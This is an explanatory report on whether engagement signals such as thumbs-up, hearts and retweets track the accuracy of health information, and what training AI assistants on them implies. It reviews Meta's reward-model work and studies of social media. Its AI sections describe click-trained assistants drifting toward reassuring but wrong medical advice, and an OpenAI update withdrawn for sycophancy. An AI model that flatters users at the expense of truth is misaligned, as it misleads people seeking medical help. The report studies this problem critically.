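# Whether user engagement signals can serve as training feedback for health answers

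## What is an engagement signal, and how does it train an assistant?

An engagement signal is a user action that a company records and uses as a measure of value, such as a like, a retweet, a thumbs-up or a return visit. Social media platforms have long used these signals to decide which posts to show. Companies that run AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, now also use them to train assistants and to choose between versions. Engagement signals are harder to use for health questions because the person asking usually cannot check the answer and may prefer a wrong one.

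A 52-year-old man might tell an assistant that his chest goes tight when he climbs the stairs and eases when he rests, and ask whether it is stress. The assistant could reply that stress often causes chest tightness, that relief with rest is a good sign, and that breathing exercises should help. It could instead reply that tightness which comes on with effort and eases with rest is the typical pattern of angina, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. It would then tell him that he needs an urgent doctor's appointment even though the pain has stopped, and an ambulance if it returns and a few minutes' rest does not relieve it. The second answer is correct, though few people would enjoy reading it. If he clicks thumbs-up under the first answer, which is reassuring but wrong, and clicks nothing under the second, and the company trains on clicks, training will push the assistant towards the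 first. Whether users do click that way, and how often, has to be measured.

Many people are in his position. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that one in four of some 800 million weekly ChatGPT users brought it health questions. The company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 230 million people a week in June, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put it at more than 300 million in July. The wording shifts between "healthcare", "health and wellness" and "health-related", so some of the growth may come from changes in definition. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* gives a figure of over 50 million health questions a day, but that combines the Copilot assistant with the Bing search engine.

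Surveys of US adults provide firmer evidence. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from June, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, the decision the man on the stairs faces. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% use chatbots for health information at least monthly, close to the 31% who use social media. The chatbot figure was 17% two years earlier, according to Becker's' *29% of US adults use AI for health information monthly*. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a volunteer panel. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, more than any other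 subject, and 49% of the panel had at least one conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject.

### The signals

Readers' reactions to a health post on a social network are mostly public, but in a chat only the person who asked can react, and only the company sees the reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta about its Meta AI chatbot, lists several of these private signals: thumbs up and down, emoji reactions, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day.

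| Signal | Who gives it | Who sees it | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retweet | A reader, passing the post to followers | The public | After a small share of views |
| Like | A reader | The public, at least as a count | After a small share of views |
| View | Nobody on purpose; the platform logs each display | The platform, often the public as a count | At every display |
| Thumbs up or down | The person who received the answer | The company | Only when the user chooses to click |
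| Emoji reaction | The person who received the answer | The company | About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, for the heart |
| Continued conversation | The person who received the answer, by typing again or stopping | The company | A yes or no for every answer |
| Return visit | The same person, by opening the app on a later day | The company | A yes or no for every user, every day |

Signals that exist for every answer, such as whether the user keeps typing, are the hardest to interpret. A user might stop because the answer satisfied them, because it annoyed them, or because they are calling their doctor. A thumbs-up is easier to interpret, but it comes only from users who choose to give one.

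Users usually don't react to an assistant's answers. The Rutgers researchers found that only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answers. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of those conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Nobody has published a comparable count for health, but if people treat medical answers similarly, very few users who click thumbs-up have checked the answer first.

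Feedback on a single answer can also include the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*, when a user of its assistant, Claude, presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID, and may train on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users who have opted out of training can still press either button, and their feedback then covers the entire conversation.

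Meta's team chose the heart, which it calls a Love Reaction, because users gave enough of them, their meaning was plain, and they correlated with long-term satisfaction. To measure satisfaction, the team checked whether new users were still active in the second week. Users had 8% higher odds of staying for every ten percentage points more of their first-day answers that they hearted. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations are adjusted for how heavily people used the chatbot on the first day. They are correlations with retention, and an assistant could keep its users while giving them bad medical advice.

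### From a click to a changed model

The company starts from its logs, which hold the conversation so far, the user's latest message, the answer and a label for each answer. In Meta's case, the label was 1 if the user added a heart and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that sent someone straight to a doctor therefore gets a 0, the same label as gibberish, unless the user added a heart.

Next the company trains a reward model, a second model that predicts a score for an answer. Han and colleagues built theirs from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 language model, replacing the part that produces text with one that outputs a single probability, p, that the user will add a heart. During training, the penalty for each prediction is −log p if the user added a heart and −log(1−p) if not. For an answer that got no heart, predicting 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.3, and predicting 0.1 gives a penalty of about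 0.1. Across a million examples, the model learns whatever features of an answer are associated with hearts.

Hearts are so rare that a model could score well by always predicting "no heart". To prevent this, Meta's team raised the share of hearted answers in the training data from 0.1% to 10%, or 100,000 answers. Collecting that many distinct hearts at the original rate takes about 100 million answers. The adjustment also inflates the predictions, so a score of 0.10 now corresponds to a true chance of about one in a thousand, but it doesn't change the ranking of answers, which the next stage uses.

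That stage is reinforcement learning, training in which a model becomes more likely to produce answers that score highly. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's version, in which the company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Meta's team used a form based on best-of-n selection, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that scores highest. The assistant wrote four answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team trained the assistant on the highest-scoring one. A company can also use best-of-n without training, by drafting several answers to each live question and showing only the one that scores highest.

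Even a small n has a strong effect. Suppose the assistant gives the man on the stairs the reassuring answer 20% of the time and the reward model always scores that answer higher. With four drafts, the chance that at least one is reassuring, and so gets selected, is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If training made the assistant match that rate exactly, a second round would raise it to 97%. Real training moves more slowly. Meta's team penalised drift from the original model's behaviour and ran on the order of 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each.

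Engagement is rarely the only score. Meta's team trained with three reward models: one for helpfulness, built from paid annotators' judgements, one for safety, and the one for hearts. They fixed the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3, and tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. OpenAI also combines several signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. In April 2025 it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an update that it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. The weight given to user approval therefore matters as much as whether it is included. A correctness score that reliably marked the stress answer as wrong could outweigh the clicks in its favour, but only if that score was applied to the question. Meta, for example, used each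 of its three reward models on a separate set of prompts.

Engagement signals are attractive because they are plentiful. OpenAI counts billions of health messages a week. If ChatGPT's users rated answers as rarely as Meta's users add hearts, they would still label more than a million health answers every week, while the physicians who work with OpenAI have reviewed about 700,000 in total.

### Choosing models and finding errors

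Companies also use the same records in ways that don't directly change the model's weights. One is the A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users before a release and compares thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Meta's team gave each of three finished models at least a million prompts and compared the rate of hearts. The reward model can replace part of this testing. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the later change in hearts from live users. Han and colleagues proposed using that score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on factuality and safety.

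An A/B test influences an assistant much less than training does. The company uses the test to make one choice among a few complete models, whereas training repeatedly rewards particular features of answers, including features no one at the company has noticed. But the test still pushes the assistant in the same direction. A company that always releases the candidate users like best is running best-of-n selection on whole models, and the effect can add up over many releases.

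The other use is finding errors for staff to review. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a reviewer can open the conversation to find out what. If the man on the stairs presses thumbs-down under the correct answer, a physician who reviews the conversation will see that the answer was right, and the click does no harm. In training, the same click would count against the answer. OpenAI also looks for errors without relying on clicks, by running automated monitors over live health conversations to flag possible factual errors. In June 2026 it reported that the share of answers with at least one flag had fallen by 71% in two months. That is good evidence of fewer errors of the kinds the monitors detect, but it doesn't cover mistakes they miss.

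### Four things a signal might track

A company that trains an assistant on an engagement signal uses the signal as a proxy, a measurable quantity that it optimises in place of what it wants. For health answers, what it wants could be at least four things. The first is source authority, which means that the publisher behind a claim is a recognised medical, academic or public body. The second is accuracy, which means that the answer agrees with the best medical evidence. The third is user approval, which is a positive reaction from the person who received the answer. The fourth is the patient's later health.

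All four can differ in the chest-pain case. The reassuring answer could link to a real hospital page about stress and still be wrong for this man, while the correct answer might cite nothing. He may dislike the correct answer and follow it anyway, or thank the assistant for it and never book the appointment. He may get the wrong answer and come to no harm for years, because angina does not always lead quickly to a heart attack. During that time he would have good reason to think the advice was right.

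So we can learn little about the other targets from a study of one. The Twitter studies found that users retweeted unverified sources more than they retweeted public health bodies. This is a finding about source authority, and an unverified source can post a true claim. Even if retweets correlated moderately with source authority, and source authority with accuracy, retweets might not track accuracy. If both correlations were 0.5, the correlation between retweets and accuracy could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Two equal correlations guarantee that the third is positive only when each is above about 0.71, which is high for measures of human behaviour.

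Users seem to separate usefulness from accuracy. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 47% of those who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. In an earlier Pew survey, from autumn 2025, only 18% rated chatbots extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found them very convenient, according to Healthcare Dive. The surveys asked different questions at different times, so the gap between 47% and 18% is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that users can give an answer a thumbs-up for its speed and clarity while doubting its accuracy.

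Later health is the training target that matters most to the patient, but it is the hardest to determine from a chat log. The person clicking may not be the patient. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 US users sent it over 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. Medical records could in principle connect an answer to what happened afterwards, and ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to link theirs since July 2026. For privacy reasons, OpenAI does not train its foundation models on those records or on any conversation that draws on them. It can still train on other health conversations unless the user has switched this off.

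## Do retweets, likes and views track the quality of health information?

Retweets, likes and views track the quality of health information weakly at best, and the direction varies between studies. Some studies found that people shared poorer material more, others found that they shared better material more, and many found no clear difference. The results differ partly because researchers defined quality differently. Some measured source authority by sorting posts according to who runs the website they link to. Others scored the material on a checklist, with items such as naming an author and giving references. Only a few assessed whether the claims were true, although accuracy is closer to what a patient needs from an assistant.

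### Links in tweets about obesity and diabetes

The finding that unverified sources got more retweets than public health bodies comes from Mejova (2018), in *Information Sources and Needs in the Obesity and Diabetes Twitter Discourse*. Mejova collected tweets from 19 July to 31 December 2017 that mentioned either condition by name: 1.06 million about obesity and 2.89 million about diabetes. (The abstract gives a total of 1.5 million tweets, but that is roughly the number of accounts that posted them.)

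The tweets linked to tens of thousands of web domains, and Mejova coded the 100 most common in each set. Most were general sites such as newspapers, social networks and link shorteners. Only 17 in the obesity set and about 30 in the diabetes set specialised in health.

Mejova called a health site "verified" if it belonged to a government or academic institution, or to a body like the American Diabetes Association. A site was "unverified" if it published health information but had no "about" page describing its credentials. Commercial publishers such as Medical News Today, which state who they are, fell between the two, as did a few personal sites. Because the "unverified" label depends on a missing "about" page, a careful doctor who never wrote one would get the label, and a company selling a fake cure could avoid it by describing itself.

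Under this coding, the obesity set had four verified and seven unverified domains, and the diabetes set had seven verified and 15 unverified. The unverified domains also supplied about two and a half times as much content as the verified ones.

For the retweet comparison, Mejova kept only accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people, with a recognisable first name and between 10 and 1,000 followers. A little over a third of the accounts passed. The comparison is therefore between links that individuals chose to post, and it excludes posts from public health bodies' own accounts. The mean numbers of retweets were as follows.

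| Topic | Verified domains | All other health domains | Unverified domains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 1.9 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Diabetes | 2.8 | 3.8 | 9.6 |

The difference between 1.9 and 3.4 for obesity was statistically significant at the 1% level, but the difference between 2.8 and 3.8 for diabetes was not. Mejova suggested that good sites with no government link, such as WebMD, had narrowed the gap for diabetes. The figures for unverified domains are the most striking but also the least certain, because Mejova reported no significance test for them and described them ambiguously. The phrase "the disparity grows to 7.1 retweets" could mean either the average for unverified domains or the gap between them and the verified ones.

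Means also summarize retweets poorly, because most posts get almost none and a few get very many. If 99 posts got two retweets each and one got 500, the mean would be about seven. Medians would have shown whether the typical unverified link did better or whether a few posts produced the whole difference.

The small number of domains makes this worse. The obesity result compares four verified domains with 13 others, so one popular diet site could account for much of it. The significance test treats every post as independent, even when hundreds link to the same site.

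Mejova's retweet counts may have favoured the unverified sites too. To catch retweets that Twitter had failed to label, Mejova removed links, usernames and the letters "RT" from each tweet and matched the remaining text. This method would probably also count separate posts with identical wording as retweets, such as a headline that a marketing site posts from many accounts.

The two groups of sites also covered different topics. In a sample of the tweets, 37% of those linking to verified obesity sites gave statistics on how common obesity is, while about a quarter of those linking to unverified sites were about dieting and weight loss. People may simply prefer to share diet tips. Some of the unverified material was dangerous. In the diabetes sample, 8% of it claimed that a diet could cure the disease, 3% claimed some other cure, and 5% gave advice on self-diagnosis. But Mejova sorted the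 tweets by theme and did not check them for accuracy, so we don't know how much of the rest was wrong, or whether the false claims were the ones that spread.

### Nutrition articles scored on a checklist

A team of nutrition researchers assessed the content more directly by scoring the articles that tweets linked to. They collected tweets from 2021 that contained the word "nutrition", picked several days at random, and kept 1,005 articles that gave the public information about diet and health. Two raters scored each article from 0 to 10, with one point for each criterion it met. The criteria included a publication date, a named author, links to good references, a quote from a specialist, a disclosure of financial interests and a headline that matched the text.

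The 267 articles with at least one retweet had a mean score of 5.73, and the 738 with none had a mean of 6.03. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.006) but small. If we picked one article from each group at random, the retweeted one would score higher about 44% of the time, counting ties as half. A figure of 50% would mean no difference. This is equivalent to a correlation of roughly −0.1.

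The association was no longer significant when the researchers compared articles within each type of source, such as news outlets, company sites and personal blogs. Twitter users may have retweeted certain kinds of publisher more, and those publishers scored lower. Or the groups may have been too small to show an association. The sample had only 18 articles from government bodies and 19 from research institutes and publishers, and none of the 55 magazine articles had a retweet. The test also used three broad quality bands instead of the full scores, which makes a small difference harder to detect.

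The study provides little evidence about posts that go viral, because most of the retweeted articles had one or two retweets and only five had more than five. The most retweeted was a high-scoring article from the World Food Programme, which António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had posted to a very large following. The next was an article of middling quality posted by a user with four million followers. In both cases, the size of the audience probably mattered more than the article.

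The scoring and sampling also have problems. The raters could see who had published each article, which may have affected their judgement. The retweeted articles came from seven days and the others from four of those days, so a difference in the news could have affected the result. Most of the scoring items measure good reporting practice, so an article that exaggerated the benefits of vitamin D could still collect points for its date, author and expert quote.

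### Tweets that doctors rated for accuracy

In *Trustworthy Health-Related Tweets on Social Media in Saudi Arabia*, Albalawi, Nikolov and Buckley (2019) asked ten doctors to rate 300 Arabic health tweets from two collections made in May and August 2018. Two doctors rated each tweet as accurate, inaccurate or uncertain. The researchers kept only the 109 tweets on which both doctors gave the same definite answer, of which 75 were accurate and 34 were inaccurate.

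Of the accurate tweets, 57% were retweeted at least once and 61% were liked, compared with 44% and 41% of the inaccurate ones. Neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.22 for retweets and P = 0.06 for likes). With so few tweets, the true difference in the share retweeted could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points in favour of inaccurate tweets to 33 points in favour of accurate ones.

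Among tweets that had any retweets, the accurate ones had more (P = 0.043). This is the most encouraging result in the Twitter research for using engagement as a signal, but it is fragile. The study examined more than 100 features of the tweets and their authors, and also found that tweets containing a kashida, a decorative stroke that stretches Arabic letters, were more likely to get a retweet. At the usual 5% threshold, about five in every hundred tests will look significant by chance.

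Popularity could also explain the result. Users who posted the retweeted tweets typically had 82 followers for every account they followed, while users who posted the tweets without retweets had about one. A popular hospital will get more retweets than an unknown user even if readers can't tell whose advice is better. Albalawi and colleagues did not adjust for popularity.

The study excluded 191 tweets, nearly two-thirds of the sample, because at least one doctor was unsure about them or the two doctors disagreed. Tweets that doctors struggled to judge would probably be hard for ordinary readers too, so excluding them may make the public look better at recognising accuracy than it is.

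The Saudi tweets help fill a gap in Mejova's study by showing how source authority related to accuracy in one sample. Health professionals and health organisations wrote 34 of the tweets, and four of those (12%) were inaccurate. Individuals with no health background wrote 30, and 12 of those (40%) were inaccurate. Knowing the source was therefore useful, but 18 of the 30 tweets from individuals with no health background were still accurate.

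### Views and likes on health videos

Researchers have compared quality with popularity much more often for video. *Is YouTube a reliable source of health-related information?* (Osman, Mohamed and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 202 papers from before September 2020, covering about 22,300 videos. Roughly a third of the papers compared quality with popularity. Twenty-three found no correlation between views and quality, and 13 found a negative one, meaning worse videos had more views. Seven found a positive correlation for both views and likes.

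A count like this is little help in judging how strong the relationship is. Many of the 23 papers could have missed a weak relationship in either direction, because the median paper covered just 94 videos. A study of that size has about a 50% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 and about a 16% chance of detecting one of 0.1.

The 13 negative results are also too many to be chance alone. If quality and popularity were unrelated everywhere, we would expect fewer than two significant negative results among the roughly 67 papers that tested for a relationship. Some of the excess would come from papers that used several quality scores and several measures of popularity. But the relationship probably differs between topics, and it is probably negative more often than positive.

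Most of these papers are also limited by how they choose videos. The researchers search YouTube for a disease, take the first results and have one or two experts score them. YouTube ranks results partly by popularity, so videos that almost nobody watched never enter the sample. The correlation among the top hundred videos may be quite different from the correlation among all videos on the topic.

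More recent research on cancer videos has had similar results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and reliability of cancer- and tumor-related videos on YouTube*, reviewed 54 studies and noted that several had found more engagement with lower-quality videos, though they urged caution about this pattern. They also found signs that the videos had improved. None of the five studies with searches from 2018 and 2019 reported a high-quality sample, while five of the 16 from 2023 to 2025 did.

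Two studies of TikTok show how much the relationship between engagement and quality can depend on the topic and the measure. Both used DISCERN, a standard questionnaire for scoring the quality of consumer health information. Its criteria include whether the material gives its sources, describes the risks of each treatment and mentions the alternatives.

*Quality of Information in Gallstone Disease Videos on TikTok* (Sun, Zheng and Wu, 2023) assessed the first 100 videos about gallstones on the Chinese version of the app. Videos with higher DISCERN scores tended to get fewer likes (a correlation of −0.30) and fewer shares (−0.23). The same raters also gave each video a single overall rating from 1 to 5 for its usefulness to patients. That rating had almost no correlation with likes (0.06) or shares (−0.04), so the result depended on how quality was measured.

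Length explains some of the negative correlation. Longer videos can cover more of the DISCERN questions, and the correlation between length and score was 0.59. Longer videos also tended to get slightly fewer likes. When length is held constant, using the paper's figures, the correlation between DISCERN score and likes weakens from −0.30 to about −0.24. News agencies posted only six of the videos, but these collected about 60% of all the likes despite scoring lower than the doctors' videos.

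*Investigating Topical Steroid Withdrawal Videos on TikTok* (Haddad, Abou Shahla and Saade, 2024) found the opposite for topical steroid withdrawal, a poorly defined condition that some people report after they stop using steroid creams. The study scored the top 100 videos under the condition's hashtag. Videos with higher DISCERN scores had more views (a correlation of 0.32), and scores on two other quality scales also correlated positively with views. Likes did not correlate with scores on any of the three scales.

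Even the better videos in this sample were poor. The average DISCERN score was 1.63 out of 5, all the videos came from personal accounts, and only ten defined the condition. Twelve recommended avoiding moisturisers, water or showers, although good evidence supports moisturising. A positive correlation in such a group means that the slightly less poor videos tended to get more views. The result for likes is also hard to trust, because one video had 33.9 million of the 49 million likes and could dominate an ordinary correlation.

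The two TikTok studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The surgeons had no data on views, so we can directly compare only likes, comments and shares. The correlations for likes were −0.30 and −0.05, and with 100 videos in each study, a difference that size could plausibly be chance.

### Doctors' videos and the strength of their evidence

A clear, well-organised video can score highly on DISCERN and similar scales even if no evidence supports its main claim. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality of Evidence of and Engagement With Video Medical Claims*, tried to fix this by grading the evidence for the claim. In June 2025 they collected 309 YouTube videos about cancer and diabetes, all by health professionals and with at least 10,000 views. They identified each video's main practical claim and looked up the source the video cited. If it cited none, they searched the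 medical literature for the best evidence.

A claim got grade A if systematic reviews or major clinical guidelines supported it, and grade D if it rested on anecdote, personal experience or nothing. Only 61 videos (20%) got an A, and 193 (62%) got a D. These grades correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.23) with DISCERN and two other common quality scales. This weakens most earlier video research, which used those scales and may have measured presentation.

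The main result was that grade D videos had 35% more views than grade A videos, after adjusting for topic, channel size, video age and video length in a statistical model. HealthDay (2026), a health news service, reported that weak videos were "35% more likely to get higher view counts". That is a different claim, because the 35% is a ratio of view counts and doesn't measure how often a weak video gets more views than a strong one.

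Before those adjustments, views did not clearly differ by grade. The median grade A video had about 141,000 views and the median grade D video about 166,000, and chance could easily explain the variation across the four grades (P = 0.83). After adjustment, the ratio was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.81, P = 0.047), so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to 81% more views.

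The other grades don't show a steady rise in views as evidence gets weaker. Grade B videos, which rested on trials or large observational studies, had an adjusted ratio of 1.41, slightly above grade D, though not significant. The 309 videos also came from only 106 creators, and the model adjusted for channel size but not for the individual creator. A few popular doctors who rarely cite guidelines could strongly affect a result this close to the significance threshold.

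Kang and colleagues also compared likes per 1,000 views. Total views depend heavily on what YouTube recommends, but this rate measures viewers' reactions to a video. It was 19.6 for videos with grade A evidence and 17.3 for those with grade D, and the differences between grades were not significant (P = 0.27).

### Official accounts and corrections that spread further

In several studies from the COVID-19 pandemic, more reliable sources got more shares. In *Retweets, Receipts, and Resistance*, Ammari, Gutowska and colleagues (2025) analysed 275,124 tweets from, to or about the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and the threads around them, dating from January 2020 to January 2022. The roughly 17,400 tweets that linked to websites on a published list of low-credibility sources averaged 2.07 retweets, compared with 228 for the CDC's own tweets and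 about 12 for the whole collection.

Nearly all of the apparent advantage for reliable information, 12 retweets per tweet against 2, comes from the CDC, which wrote 4% of the tweets and received 2.69 million of the 3.33 million retweets. Apart from the CDC's tweets and the low-credibility ones, the remaining 246,000 averaged about 2.5 retweets, only slightly more than the 2.07 for low-credibility tweets. Many of the 246,000 had no link, so even this doesn't compare reliable links with unreliable ones.

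Ammari and colleagues could not rule out that Twitter had hidden or removed low-credibility posts, in which case the low count of such posts would reflect the company's moderation policy rather than what users wanted to share. They also found that accounts with Twitter's verification badge got more retweets, even though some of these accounts regularly linked to low-credibility sites.

In a smaller sample from March 2020, corrections also got more retweets than false claims. McGlynn, Baryshevtsev and Dayton (2020), in *Misinformation more likely to use non-specific authority references*, collected tweets about the myths that gargling kills the coronavirus and that people can test themselves for infection by holding their breath. The 577 tweets that repeated a myth averaged 11 retweets, and the 645 that challenged one averaged 29.

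Here, too, audience sizes differed enormously, with an average of 161,000 followers for people who challenged the myths and 3,300 for people who repeated them. Per thousand followers, the myths got about 3.3 retweets and the corrections about 0.2. That comparison is rough, since a single account with 46 million followers makes up over 40% of the higher average. Retweets also varied so much from tweet to tweet that the difference between 11 for myths and 29 for corrections could be chance. Corrections can spread widely when prominent accounts post them, but we can't tell from this study which message readers preferred.

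In the same study, among tweets that repeated a myth, those that credited a vague authority, such as "Taiwanese experts" or a doctor friend, had about a tenth of the odds of being retweeted. Readers may have been suspicious of these vague sources. Naming a specific authority, such as the CDC, made no detectable difference.

The strongest association between authority and engagement comes from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. In *Identifying features of source and message that influence the retweeting*, Xie and Liu (2022) studied 4,396 posts by official health accounts during the first month of the Wuhan lockdown. Posts from national authorities got 7.8 times as many reposts as posts from provincial ones, after adjustment for follower count and features such as pictures, video and topic.

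That adjustment makes this result more useful than a raw count, but the comparison is narrow. Only two of the 33 accounts were national, so the result could reflect something particular about those two. All 33 were official, so the data don't show how they would have done against a wellness blog. People could also repost a national announcement just because it is relevant to the whole country rather than one province. The paper also contains errors, including a negative rate ratio for posts that expressed uncertainty, which is mathematically impossible, although the figure of 7.8 does agree with the rest of the model.

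### How far the evidence goes

The studies are easier to compare once we separate what each one counted as better information.

| Study | What counted as better | What got more engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Mejova | Link to a government, academic or similar site | The other sites; significant for obesity only |
| Nutrition articles from 2021 | Higher checklist score | Lower-scoring articles, slightly |
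| Osman and colleagues | Various quality scores | Usually neither; worse videos more often than better ones |
| Sun and colleagues | Higher DISCERN score | Worse videos; neither on a second scale |
| Haddad and colleagues | Higher DISCERN score | Better videos for views; neither for likes |
| Kang and colleagues | Stronger medical evidence | Neither in raw views; weaker evidence after adjustment |
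| Albalawi and colleagues | Accurate according to two doctors | Accurate tweets, with wide uncertainty |
| McGlynn and colleagues | Challenging a known myth | Corrections, from much larger accounts |
| Ammari and colleagues | Not linking to a low-credibility site | Other tweets, mostly because of the CDC's own account |
| Xie and Liu | National rather than provincial authority | National authorities |

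This is good evidence that retweets track reliability poorly. No study found a relationship between engagement and quality strong enough to pick out good health information, and most reported correlations were weaker than about 0.3 in either direction. It is much weaker evidence that people generally share worse health information more. In the two Twitter studies that judged whether the content was true, accurate posts tended to get more retweets, but neither study can exclude a difference of zero. The studies that found the opposite tendency mostly measured who published the material or how well it was presented.

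If engagement were unrelated to accuracy, selecting the most popular answers for training would give about the same accuracy as selecting at random. If popular answers were reliably less accurate, it would do worse than random selection. The social media evidence suggests that engagement is probably unrelated to accuracy generally, though popular posts are more accurate on some topics and less accurate on others.

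Nearly all of this evidence is observational, apart from a vaccination experiment in Indonesia that varied the content of tweets. Retweets depend on how many people see a post, and none of the Twitter studies could divide retweets by views. A post from a large account, or one that the platform promoted, would get many retweets even if most people who saw it ignored it.

The Twitter data are also old, running from 2017 to January 2022. Twitter's verification badge, which used to mark public bodies and well-known people, became part of a paid subscription in late 2022, and Twitter became X in July 2023. Badged accounts got more retweets in the CDC data, so the badge change alone could have altered which health posts spread, and the retweet figures may not apply to X today. The evidence on video is more recent. Kang and colleagues collected their view counts in June 2025, and the link between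 popularity and evidence was still weak.

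## Why do sharing and reliability come apart, and does that carry over to private chats?

A post's retweet count depends on how many people see it, whether it surprises or moves them, how sharing it would make them look, whether they think about its accuracy, and whether they can tell a true medical claim from a false one. Only the last two relate to truth. A private chat with an assistant removes some of these influences but not others, so the retweet evidence can only partly apply there.

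Exposure is the simplest reason that sharing doesn't always track reliability, since even a poor post can get many retweets if its author has a large following or the post is ranked highly. Researchers have to keep the audience the same and vary the post to learn what readers prefer.

### The vaccination campaign in Indonesia

In *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, the economists Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023) report a randomised experiment they ran on Twitter between July 2015 and February 2016. They recruited 37 Indonesian celebrities and nine organisations, with over 11 million followers in total, and 1,032 ordinary users, most of them students. All the participants let the researchers post from their accounts. The researchers drew the tweets from a bank of 550 messages promoting childhood vaccination, all approved by the Ministry of Health, and randomly assigned which message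 went out from which account and when. Twitter still showed posts in chronological order, so its ranking could not favour one kind of message.

The researchers also randomized whether each tweet displayed its source, which was either a link or the Twitter handle of an organization such as the health ministry. For example, one tweet listed the months for a baby's four polio doses and included a question about whether the reader's child was up to date, with or without the ministry's handle at the end. The researchers left out messages on topics that the government considered sensitive, because those always displayed a source.

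Citing a source cut retweets and likes together by 26.3% (p = 0.051), though the data are compatible with anything from a 46% drop to almost no change. Retweets alone fell by 27% (p = 0.048) and likes by 24% (p = 0.13). The ministry had approved all the messages, whether or not they displayed a source, so the drop doesn't show that people prefer false claims. But a system that selected these tweets by engagement would have favoured the versions without a source, which were harder to check.

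Alatas and colleagues offer one explanation based on reputation. Retweeting a health message can help followers and show them that the user is good at spotting reliable information. A citation adds to the first benefit by making the message more credible. It reduces the second because it takes no special judgement to see that a message from the health ministry is probably reliable. Sharing falls if the loss of reputation outweighs the gain in credibility. Under this theory, a citation could raise or lower sharing, but the experiment did not test the theory directly. An earlier version of the paper, *When Celebrities Speak* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019), also suggested that a message with a source may seem less new or less authentic.

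The figures for likes give a rough check on the reputation theory. Twitter did not push a user's likes to their followers, so a like did less for the user's reputation than a retweet. If reputation were the whole explanation, citations should have reduced likes much less than retweets. The two estimates are almost the same, but the one for likes is too imprecise to settle the matter, since it is consistent with anything from a 47% drop to an 8% rise. This matters for AI assistants because a thumbs-up resembles a like more than a retweet. If people find cited messages duller, the effect could appear in a private chat too.

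The effect also depended on who wrote the tweet. According to the 2019 version, a citation halved retweets when a celebrity passed on an ordinary user's message, and cut them by 29% when the celebrity wrote the message. It made no detectable difference when an organisation wrote it, perhaps because readers already treated the organisation as the source.

The author's name had a larger effect than the citation. When a celebrity appeared as the author of a message, the celebrity's followers retweeted or liked it three times as often as when the celebrity retweeted it from an ordinary user. Users one step further along the retweet chain saw only the original author and the last person to retweet. They responded 72% more often when they could see that a celebrity had written the message than when the celebrity's part was hidden. Alatas and colleagues estimate that interest in the message itself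 accounts for only a third of the response to a celebrity's tweet.

Visible popularity did not seem to affect retweeting. The researchers had up to 15 extra accounts retweet some messages, which raised the count readers saw, and found no effect on further retweets. Repeated exposure did matter at first. Users who saw two campaign tweets in a day retweeted about twice as often as users who saw one, which is roughly what we would expect from having twice as many chances.

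The researchers phoned 2,441 followers after about half the celebrities had tweeted, to find out whether the campaign had changed anything offline. Seeing 15 more campaign tweets raised the chance of recognising the hashtag by about a fifth, from a base of 8%. It may also have taught some people that Indonesia makes its own vaccines, which matters there because of a rumour that vaccines contain pig products. The researchers found no improvement on three other topics and no change in whether people vaccinated their own children, although respondents reported somewhat more vaccination among friends and neighbours. The researchers could not use the survey to compare messages with and without a source, so the less popular versions may have been at least as persuasive.

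### Novelty, emotion and identity

In the Indonesian campaign, tweets that corrected myths spread further than tweets with other facts. Novelty could explain this, since a correction surprises anyone who believed the myth, but people may also enjoy arguing about familiar rumours. Novelty can help accurate information spread, but it favours false claims, mainly because someone who invents a false claim, such as a fake cure, can make it as surprising as they like, while an honest report has to match the evidence.

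*Assessing the Credibility and Authenticity of Social Media Content* (Jenkins, Ilicic and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 25 experiments on what makes posts believable. In one, students found a Facebook post about the benefits of exercise more credible than one about the risks of not exercising, and the benefits post also produced more positive emotions. The experiment measured belief, not sharing, and exercise is a mild subject, but the result suggests that people may trust the same health advice more when it is pleasant to hear.

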